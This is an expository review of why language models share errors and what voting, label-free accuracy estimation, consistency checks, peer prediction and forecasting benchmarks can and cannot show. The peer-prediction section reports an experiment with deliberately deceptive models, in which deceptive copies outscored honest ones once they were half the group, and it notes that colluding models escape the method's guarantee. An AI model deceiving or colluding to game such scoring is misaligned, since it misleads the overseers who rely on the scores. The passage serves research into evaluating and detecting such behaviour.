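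Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models share the most errors. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement on wrong answers, and having the same basic architecture added about 8. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on wrong answers about 14 percentage points more often than two average models. The effect of accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for company and, where they had the data, architecture and size.

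This does not necessarily mean that better models think more alike. As models improve, they stop missing ordinary questions, and their remaining mistakes may come mostly from questions with one very tempting wrong option. Some apparent mistakes may instead be errors in the answer key. Ding found a science question where the key listed B, but GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered D. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key needs checking.

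Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is an average over questions, so it is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' figures for pairs. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

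### Asking the same models again

An easier way to gather votes is to ask one model the same question many times. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this with five open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. They collected 25 answers per question from each model and took the majority answer, then pooled all five models for 125 votes per question. The questions covered reading comprehension, common sense, future events and expert knowledge. Neither majority voting nor four other voting rules consistently improved on a single answer. One of the four was the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted.

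Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of a model removes random errors but not consistent ones, because it favors whatever answer the model already tends to give. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 60% of runs, the majority of a large sample will almost certainly be right, but at 40% it will almost certainly be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* states the general result that, with enough samples, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

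The experiment was too small to rule out modest gains. Three of its four question sets had 100 questions and the fourth had 35. On reading comprehension, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model scored 74% with single answers and 80% with the majority answer, but the uncertainty range for the majority score ran from 72% to 88%. The 35 expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had screened out questions that leading models answered correctly, so agreement looks like a worse guide to the truth there than it would on ordinary questions.

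All the voting rules performed at chance on the questions about future events. The five models had between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. None was a frontier model, so the result does not show how well current frontier models forecast.

### Where the shared errors come from

Shared training text is the most obvious cause, but none of these studies measures how many shared errors come from it. Measuring this would require access to training data that the largest developers keep private.

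Shared knowledge can't be the only cause of agreement, because some pairs of models also agreed more often than chance in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' test with random characters. The researchers used 10,000 such prompts and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for a model's overall preference for one letter. If two models choose A, B, C and D equally often, the highest value, 0.35, means that the pair matched on about 51% of prompts instead of the 25% expected by chance. Some models must therefore have responded in similar ways to the particular characters in each prompt. The pattern of agreement was much the same whether the researchers switched random variation off or turned it up. They attribute the agreement to similarities in how the models are built, but the test can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

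The format of a test may also increase agreement between models. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version still chose D only about 15% of the time. Two models that both avoid the last option will agree more often for a reason unrelated to the subject. Showing each model the options in a different random order would remove this source of agreement.

Similar training is another cause of agreement, and using models from different companies does not remove it. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. Manrique and colleagues also found that models clustered by ability, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude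 Sonnet 4.5. However, they measured raw agreement, which rises with accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows why a more varied panel may accept almost as many false claims. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is

p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Suppose two models from the same family each have an error rate of 20%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They jointly accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the new model has an error rate of 25%, the joint figure only falls to 9.5%. Its extra mistakes cancel most of the benefit of the lower correlation. Gorbett and colleagues measured these two correlations within and across families, using classifiers that read the models' internal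 activity. With one type of classifier, joint acceptance was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but with another type it was slightly higher across families.

Models may also copy one another. Developers sometimes train a new model on an older one's answers, and many of the websites they collect training data from now contain text written by chatbots. The most suspicious pair in Kim and colleagues' data, one model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between them. Either copying or a shared base model would explain the match, but the answers alone can't show which.

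In everyday use, chatbots can also share errors through common retrieval, where several of them search the web and find the same page. This did not cause the errors in the Colombian study, because the models had no internet access. Search can make every chatbot more accurate while making their agreement weaker evidence. The jury-theorem entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar trade-off for people who discuss a case before voting, where sharing sources makes each person better informed but also makes their judgments more alike.

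The studies do not establish how much each cause contributes. Coming from the same company has a fairly small effect, and neither web search nor shared facts are necessary for models to agree. Much of the correlation probably comes from what most developers share, such as large overlapping text collections and similar training methods. If so, a panel with one model from each company is less diverse than it looks. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

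### What agreement is still worth

Correlated votes are still evidence. On Kohli's main test, the odds that the panel's majority was right were 2.6 to 1 across all items and 10 to 1 when the vote was unanimous. Unanimity raised the odds about fourfold, whereas a unanimous vote by independent judges would have given odds of thousands to one.

Disagreement was a useful warning. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Those items contained about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, so a person who checked them could have caught nine mistakes in ten. But that person would have had to check 68% of all items and would still have missed the 29 mistakes that were unanimous.

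*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the ICML 2026 version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper, suggests that agreement itself may be a sign that a question needs checking. This seems wrong as a general rule, since Kohli's panel made mistakes about four times as often when its members disagreed as when they agreed. But agreement could be a bad sign on questions chosen because models fail them, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam.

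Comparing a vote with the best single model also understates the value of voting, because finding the best model requires an answer key. The 15 models in the Colombian study had an average accuracy of 0.75, while their joint vote scored 0.843, higher than 11 of the models. Someone with no idea which model to trust would therefore have done better, on average, by following the vote than by picking a model at random. In practice, users know something about which models are strong, so the real advantage is smaller.

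Ding tested when agreement is a usable proxy for correctness, using repeated answers from three versions of GPT-4.1. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the majority answer was more likely to be correct when agreement was higher, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was weakest for the full GPT-4.1, whose answers were so consistent that agreement hardly distinguished right ones from wrong ones. In every comparison, the correlation was stronger on mathematics problems, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on science questions with four options. This fits Lewis's point that agreement means more when there are many ways to be wrong.

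Agreement was also useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding calculated that stopping once a consensus had formed would take 60% fewer samples without increasing errors. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that the runs came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts. The results therefore describe agreement across different wordings as well as across repeated runs.

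Researchers may be able to recover some independence between models by choosing them for diversity. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models answered 100 open-ended prompts. They used a file-compression program to measure how much structure two models' replies share, since similar texts compress better together. Pairs with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten separate tests, although the link was modest. Panels of five chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. The diversity score requires no answer key, so researchers could use it to choose a panel for questions without settled answers. They would still have to assume that models that differ on ordinary prompts also make different mistakes on those questions.

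### From marked questions to contested ones

Like CAPA, the effective number of votes can't be calculated without an answer key, because it depends on which answers are errors. A researcher who applies Kohli's 2.18 to a dispute about a death toll assumes that models' errors are as correlated there as on sentence pairs. The errors could be more correlated if most of the models' training data about the dispute comes from two or three reports, or less correlated if the sources conflict and different models follow different ones.

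Some evidence suggests that agreement is less informative on harder cases. On the 179 items in Kohli's main test where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, compared with 2.18 over the whole set. But the answer key is also least trustworthy where people disagree, so some of the extra shared errors on those items may be defensible readings of the sentences.

Even voters who reason independently are limited by the evidence they share. The jury-theorem entry describes a version of Condorcet's theorem in which evidence can mislead. If the shared evidence points towards the truth on 80% of questions and away from it on 20%, a very large group will be right 80% of the time, and adding more voters won't improve that. Answer keys mostly cover questions where the evidence has turned out to be good enough to settle them. On an open question, a unanimous panel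 may have read the evidence correctly and still be wrong because the evidence is misleading.

Condorcet's theorem also requires each voter to be right more than half the time. Researchers can check this on settled questions but not on contested ones. If voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, if nine independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time.

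Sometimes the dispute is about the standard for a correct answer. All 15 models in the Colombian study were marked wrong under the answer key on a criminal-law question about when the law begins to protect life, and Manrique and colleagues list "contested doctrine" as the likely cause. A lawyer who follows another doctrine might count some of those answers as correct.

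## Can the truth be recovered from the models' answers alone?

Calculating accuracy, CAPA or the effective number of votes requires knowing which answers are wrong. Statisticians have looked for ways around this requirement since the 1970s, first for medical records and diagnostic tests and more recently for language models. Some methods estimate each respondent's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Others search for contradictions or have respondents predict one another's answers.

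### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with errors in patient records. Their method estimates how often each observer is wrong even when nobody knows the patient's true condition. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, describe how researchers usually apply it:

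- Guess the correct answers, usually by majority vote.
- Treat the guess as an answer key and work out how often each rater errs.
- Count the votes again, giving more weight to the raters who erred less, and use the result as the new guess.
- Repeat until the guess stops changing.

Each round makes the estimates fit the observed answers better, but the process can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one, depending on the first guess.

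For three models and yes/no questions, a short calculation does the same job. It is the core of the triplet method, which *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) used to estimate the accuracy of automatic labelling sources. Suppose that half the claims are true and that each model is equally accurate on true and false ones. Let +1 stand for "true" and −1 for "false", both in the models' verdicts and in the correct answers. If a model is right with probability p, the average product of its verdicts and the correct answers is a = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is 0 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a model that is always right.

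Nobody can observe a, but anyone can multiply two models' verdicts and average the products. If the models' errors are independent, that average equals a₁ × a₂. Suppose it is 0.36 for every pair, which means that each pair agrees on 68% of the claims:

- a₁ × a₂ = 0.36, a₁ × a₃ = 0.36 and a₂ × a₃ = 0.36
- a₁² = (a₁ × a₂) × (a₁ × a₃) ÷ (a₂ × a₃) = 0.36 × 0.36 ÷ 0.36 = 0.36
- a₁ = 0.6, so p = (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8

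Model 1 is therefore right 80% of the time, and so are the other two. The calculation also works for models of unequal quality. If the three averages were 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, the accuracies would be 90%, 80% and 70%, and the most accurate model would be the one that agrees most with the others. These accuracies then determine how much weight each vote gets. If the 90% model answers "true" and the other two answer "false", the best model's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for "true", but the other two votes together give odds of (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 9.3 to 1, for "false", so "false" narrowly wins.

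The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the models beat chance. The equation a₁² = 0.36 has a second solution, −0.6, which would mean that each model is right 20% of the time. Three such models would agree as often as three that are right 80% of the time. *Embroid* (2023) excludes the second solution by assuming that every source is better than random, while Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most sources are. As with Condorcet's theorem, researchers can't check whether this assumption holds on contested questions.

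The other assumption is that the models' errors are independent given the correct answer. If all three models copy one source, every average product is 1 and the calculation gives each model an accuracy of 100%, however accurate the source is. Partial dependence also inflates the estimate. If the errors of two equally accurate models have correlation r, their average product is a² + (1 − a²) × r. For models that are right 70% of the time, with the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine judges, the average product is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.39 = 0.49, and the calculation would give an accuracy of 85%.

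With exactly three models, the three agreement rates are just enough to calculate three accuracies, leaving nothing to test the assumption with. A larger panel allows some checking. Parisi and colleagues studied a "cartel", a minority of raters who follow a target of their own instead of the truth, and showed that it leaves a separate pattern in the table of agreement between raters. But their equations imply that a cartel of all the raters would leave no such pattern, because agreement within a cartel depends only on how closely each member follows the shared target. If every model learned a disputed figure from the same report and deviated from it only at random, the table would look exactly like one from independent raters, and the method would measure how faithfully each model repeats the report.

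Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene method to estimate the error rates of 15 open-weight models from their answers alone. Two models can't both accept more false claims than the better one accepts, so the better model's estimated error rate should be a ceiling on their shared errors. But when the models' text answers were checked against the answer key, shared errors exceeded that ceiling in 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and dataset. The method had counted some of the agreement on false claims as evidence of accuracy.

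Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the same assumption on repeated answers from single models. Seven open-weight models judged whether each of 250 responses to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times under each of three prompts. On the 150 responses that were about evenly split between right and wrong, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard method that treats the ratings as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for the rate of false acceptances never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

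Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between ratings. On the evenly split responses, 90% of the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value. This is an improvement, but they prove that the corrected method can't work when a model always repeats itself, because ten identical ratings contain no more information than one. The method also assumes that the model accepts true claims more often than false ones.

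Medical statisticians have similar corrections for diagnostic tests that tend to fail on the same patients. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that analysts who use these corrections have to know which tests depend on each other, ideally from an understanding of how the tests work. Two blood tests for the same substance, for example, would clearly depend on each other. Outsiders rarely know enough about language models' training data to say which models share a source on a given topic.

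### What remains without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop the independence assumption altogether and ask what a panel's answers reveal about the share of claims that are true. They prove that the share could be anything from 0 to 1. The proof is short:

- The answers a researcher sees are a mixture of the models' answers to true claims and their answers to false claims, in proportions set by the unknown share.
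- Without a key, the researcher can't separate the two groups, so any two groups that add up to the observed mixture are possible.
- One possibility is that the models answer true claims and false claims in exactly the same way. The mixture then looks the same whatever the proportions are.
- Every share from 0 to 1 therefore fits the observed answers perfectly.

Suppose that five models judge 1,000 claims, and all five accept the same 600 and reject the other 400. They could give these same answers in three different cases. The 600 may be true and the other 400 false, so the models made no mistakes. All 1,000 may be false, and the models share a habit that leads them to accept 600. Or all 1,000 may be true, and the models share a blind spot for the 400 they reject.

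More data doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues show that if a procedure always returns an interval guaranteed to contain the correct share 95% of the time, that interval must be the whole range from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples. It also doesn't help to assume, as seems safe, that true claims receive at least as many "true" verdicts as false claims do, because this still allows both to receive the same number, which is the case that causes the trouble.

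If models err independently, any agreement beyond chance shows that they respond to the truth, because their answers would be unrelated if they didn't depend on whether a claim was true. But if models may share habits or sources, their agreement can come from those instead.

The way out that Chen and colleagues propose is to bring in information from outside, in the form of minimum hit rates. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that a model accepts, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. If a researcher knows that each is at least a certain size, the share of true claims must lie between two limits:

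(accepted share + specificity − 1) ÷ specificity ≤ true share ≤ accepted share ÷ sensitivity

Suppose a model accepts 600 of 1,000 claims, its sensitivity is at least 0.9 and its specificity is at least 0.8. The upper limit on the share of true claims is 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67, because with more than 667 true claims the model would accept more than 600. The lower limit is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.50. With 500 true claims, the model could accept all of them and at most 20% of the 500 false ones, for a total of 600. With fewer true claims, it could not reach 600. The share of true claims therefore lies between 0.50 and 0.67, however strongly the model's errors are correlated with those of other models.

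Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,000 chatbot responses that experts had classified as toxic or harmless. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, flagged 56% of them. It caught 80% of the toxic responses and cleared 87% of the harmless ones, which puts the toxic share between 0.50 and 0.71. The experts' figure was 0.65. Adding two weaker models did not narrow the range. If only the number of models that flagged each response had been recorded, and not which ones, the range would have been 0.35 to 0.73, since the best model's vote would count no more than the worst's. The example is favourable because the accuracy rates came from the same 1,000 responses. When the researchers replaced them with cautious lower estimates, the range widened to 0.47 to 0.74.

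Researchers cannot measure hit rates directly on a contested topic, so they would have to borrow them from settled questions. There is good reason to doubt that these rates carry over, because a question is usually settled when the evidence is clear, and the answer then appears in many of the texts that models learn from. Similarly, the sensitivity of a diagnostic test can depend on how severe the disease is. When it does, a rate measured on patients with advanced disease is too high for patients with early signs, and hit rates from settled questions may likewise be too high for contested ones.

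The bounds can be wrong if the assumed hit rates are wrong. Suppose that the model in the example still accepts 90% of true claims on a contested topic but rejects only 60% of false ones, and that 40% of the claims are true. It would accept 0.9 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 60% of all the claims. A researcher who assumed a specificity of at least 0.8 would still calculate that between 50% and 67% of the claims are true, a range that excludes the correct figure of 40%.

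Comparing several models can sometimes reveal that borrowed hit rates are too high. If one model accepts only 30% of the claims and its sensitivity is at least 0.9, at most a third of the claims can be true. If another accepts 70% and its specificity is at least 0.8, at least 62.5% must be true. These bounds contradict each other, so at least one hit rate must be wrong. But this check only works when the models disagree. If all of them become equally lenient towards false claims on a contested topic, their ranges will overlap and the check won't detect the error.

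When the truth is unknown, the best available substitute is probably to measure hit rates on claims that were contested when the models were trained and that later evidence settled. The claims settled first may be easier, so it would be wise to use lower hit rates than those measured and accept a wider range.

### Contradictions

A model that accepts both a claim and its opposite has made a mistake, and a researcher can see this without knowing which is true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks of this kind in 2024 for evaluating models on questions whose answers people can't grade. The checks also work for probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that 2027 will be warmer worldwide than 2026 and, when asked separately, a 45% chance that it won't be. These should add up to 100% but add up to 115%. Someone who bought bets at those prices, paying 70 cents and 45 cents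 for tickets worth a dollar each if they win, would spend $1.15 and get back exactly $1 whatever the outcome.

Passing such a check proves very little about a model's accuracy. A model that gives 50% to each of two outcomes is consistent but uninformative, and one that gives 90% to the outcome that doesn't happen and 10% to the one that does is also consistent.

Gorbett and colleagues extended the check from one model to two. Their consistency floor gives a minimum for how many false claims both models accept. The researcher pairs claims so that exactly one in each pair is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." Each model judges the two claims separately. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The floor is the share of pairs on which this happens.

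In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, they also both accept the true claim. A researcher without an answer key can count only those six, so the floor is 6%, while the actual rate of shared errors is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the researchers call a flip.

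When both models flip a pair, their answers are fully consistent with each other. Both might say that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and deny that it is smaller. People can spot this mistake only because they know the right answer. On a claim about a disputed death toll, the same pattern would look just like the answers of two models that agree on the truth.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better floor exists without further assumptions, and that the only ceiling is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim. If that happened in 95 of the 100 pairs, the rate of shared errors could be anywhere from 6% to 95%. In their experiments, the typical ceiling for text answers was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while the actual rate was between 2% and 33%.

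Across four datasets, the floor detected 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their text answers, after the researchers adjusted the threshold for counting an answer as "yes". Before the adjustment it detected 71% to 98%, but the models tended to say "yes" to everything and so accepted both claims. With the adjusted threshold, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted on three of the datasets was false, and the floor was enough to show that at least 2% to 11% was.

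The floor is least useful for the models people are most likely to trust. A model trained to be consistent rarely accepts both claims, so nearly all its errors are flips, and its floor is close to zero no matter how often it is wrong. The experiments used models that answered without reasoning first. Models that do reason first probably contradict themselves less, which would lower the floor further.

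Suitable pairs are also hard to write on contested subjects, because the guarantee fails if both claims can be true or both false. "Working from home raises productivity" and "Working from home lowers productivity" are both false if it makes no difference, and both could be true of different jobs. A usable pair would specify a group of workers, a measure and a period, with one claim that productivity rose and another that it did not. Naming one measure removes some of the dispute, since people disagree partly about which measure to use. The researcher also has to let models say that the evidence is insufficient. A model that declines to accept either claim for that reason has not contradicted itself.

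### Predicting other answers

Other methods also ask respondents what they expect others to say. The surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in *Nature* in 2017, picks the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted, so it can find the correct answer even when most people are wrong.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is better known. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" and expect 95% of others to do the same. The other 20% know the answer is "no", but they also know the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say "yes".

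| | Share of people | Predicted "yes" vote |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | 80% | 95% |
| Answer "no" | 20% | 80% |
| Average prediction | | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% |

"Yes" gets 80% of the vote, less than the predicted 92%, while "no" gets 20%, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule selects "no". The rule works because people who know the answer also know how others go wrong, while those who are mistaken don't expect much disagreement. It fails if nobody knows the answer, if the people who know can't foresee the others' mistake, or if a wrong answer is more popular than expected for some other reason.

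Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the rule by asking five models to answer questions and predict what percentage of language models would answer "yes". On 100 factual questions about short texts, the rule scored between 60% and 82% for individual models, within about two points of a majority vote. On 100 questions about future events, it scored between 48% and 52%, no better than chance. On 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it was wrong so often that the opposite rule, which picks the answer with fewer votes than predicted, was right 80% of the time.

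The result on the expert questions is weak evidence of how the rule usually performs, because that exam consists of questions that leading models had failed. The paper is also inconsistent about this result. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on the same questions, but the figures for individual models, from 8% to 29%, don't support that. Still, if a rule points towards the truth on one set of questions and away from it on another, nobody can know from the rule alone which way it will point on a new set.

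The failure has two likely causes. Repeated answers from one model draw on the same knowledge, so no group of them reflects expertise that the rest lack. The models were also good at predicting how the panel would vote. If every prediction were exact, no answer would be surprisingly popular, and the rule would have only random differences to work with. On a question like whether microbes ever lived on Mars, the rule has a more basic problem, because no respondent has access to the answer.

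Peer prediction uses expectations differently. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a separate model, called the expert, predict other models' answers. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. For each pair of answers, it calculates the probability of the second answer before and after reading the first, and the score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If reading model A's answer raises the probability of model B's answer from 20% to 40%, A's score is log(0.40) − log(0.20) = 0.69. If the probability drops to 10%, the score is −0.69. Each model's final score is an average over all the others. The idea is that someone who has solved a problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, whereas a vague or misleading answer is little help in predicting other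 answers.

The method has a mathematical guarantee that if all the models start from the same expectations about how answers are distributed, none can raise its expected score by misreporting its answer while the others are honest. A weaker version holds when their expectations differ, provided the pool of models is large and varied. Honesty here means reporting the answer a model privately holds, whether or not it is correct, so ten models that hold and report the same mistaken view all count as honest.

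Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, law, medicine and other subjects. All of them had known answers, which the researchers kept out of the scoring and used only to check the results. The scores tracked accuracy in some fields and not in others:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
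| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

These correlations are between averages over whole subject areas. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was at most 0.19, and it was negative when the expert was the largest model tested. The researchers point out that a correlation between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong mark tends to be low even when the score is useful.

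The negative figure for general knowledge is the most worrying for contested questions. The researchers suggest that the method works better in science and mathematics because models' expectations differ less there. Another possible reason is that the reasoning behind a correct answer in mathematics helps to predict other answers, while a common misconception predicts other answers simply by being common. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

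Peer prediction was better at penalising deliberate deception. Qiu and colleagues trained a small model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it again to prefer high-scoring answers. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. However, in one experiment with four copies of a model, the honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when they made up half the group or more. With a smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The guarantee doesn't cover models that collude. Models that make the same honest mistake could also score well, because their answers help to predict one another even without collusion.

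### What answers alone can certify

Two contradictory answers cannot both be correct, so at least one is wrong. The same is true when two models give opposite verdicts on a precisely worded claim. Researchers can count such errors on any question, including one that nobody will ever settle.

The models' answers alone are not enough to establish that a claim is true. Unless logic settles the claim, it could be false and models that learned from the same misleading sources could still give the same answers. A calculation that uses only those answers must return the same result whether the claim is true or false. Methods that go further add information or assumptions, such as independent errors, hit rates measured elsewhere or an informed minority. These may be reasonable for a particular set of questions, but the evidence for them has to come from outside the answers.

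If newer models agree with each other more than older ones did and contradict themselves less, the Dawid-Skene method will estimate that they are more accurate, and the consistency floor will fall. Both would happen whether the models had learned more of the truth or settled on the same coherent mistakes, so researchers can't use these measures to tell which occurred.

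## What can be learned once a predicted event has happened?

When a predicted event has happened, or its deadline has passed, researchers can check whether the models that agreed beforehand were accurate. One outcome is weak evidence of accuracy, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together.

### Scoring a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

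Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 50% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a score of q × (1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest only when p = q.

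Some plausible rules lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Logarithmic scores, which depend on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, are also proper, but they penalize confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

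A forecaster can earn a poor Brier score in two ways, which a standard formula separates:

average Brier score = calibration error + f × (1 − f) − discrimination

Here f is the share of events that happened. To calculate the other two terms, a researcher groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of that group's events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and f. It measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. A model that is well calibrated but uninformative has a discrimination of zero.

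### Agreeing badly and disagreeing well

Suppose models A and B forecast the same 100 events. A gives every event 90%, B gives every event 88%, and 60 of the events happen. The models agree to within two points, but both are badly calibrated. Their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.32, worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50%.

Suppose models C and D forecast whether each of 400 bills will pass a parliament. C's only information is whether the government backs each bill, and D's is whether the opposition does.

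| Who backs the bill | Bills | Passed | Model C | Model D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 90 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Government only | 100 | 50 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Opposition only | 100 | 50 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

C and D are 40 points apart on half the bills, but both are perfectly calibrated. C gave 70% to 200 bills, of which 140 passed, and 30% to the other 200, of which 60 passed. The same is true of D. Each scores 0.21, while the average of their forecasts scores 0.19 because it uses the information in both.

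The average is still too cautious. When it is 70%, 90% of the bills pass, because two independent reasons to expect success are stronger together than either is alone. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater that corrects for such caution. The system averages ten runs, uses another model to settle disagreements, and moves the result away from 50% by multiplying the log odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. The researchers attribute the caution mainly to post-training, but averaging forecasts based on different information can also cause it, as in the example of the bills.

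### How good AI forecasters are now

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. Those questions make up half the test and are often about one-off events. The other half is about data series such as share prices, where computers have an obvious advantage.

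The human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered once, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the test's public data. By August 2026 their score rested on 57 market questions and 521 data questions. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed past score, not with people who are still forecasting. The objection is sound, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. In July 2026 the institute announced a new round of human forecasts for that autumn.

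FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus, avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months. In the spring 2026 round, which ran from 7 January to 15 April, Metaculus compared 173 bots on 297 questions. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus compared its combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every round:

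| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero means a tie. On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome roughly 20% more probability than the bots did. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The 95% interval for the spring score runs from −4.9 to 2.4, so either side could have had a modest lead.

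People kept more of their advantage when forecasting individually. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The best AI teams therefore forecast about as well as a team of skilled people, and the best single bots do almost as well as the best individual people.

### Do models make the same forecasts?

If several AI systems are this good, combining their forecasts should produce better ones, provided the forecasts differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, using 113 yes/no questions from the April to June 2025 tournament. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open OpenAI model they had trained further on forecasting questions. They work for Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters.

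Their explanation rests on an exact identity for forecasts that are averaged:

error of the average = average error − diversity

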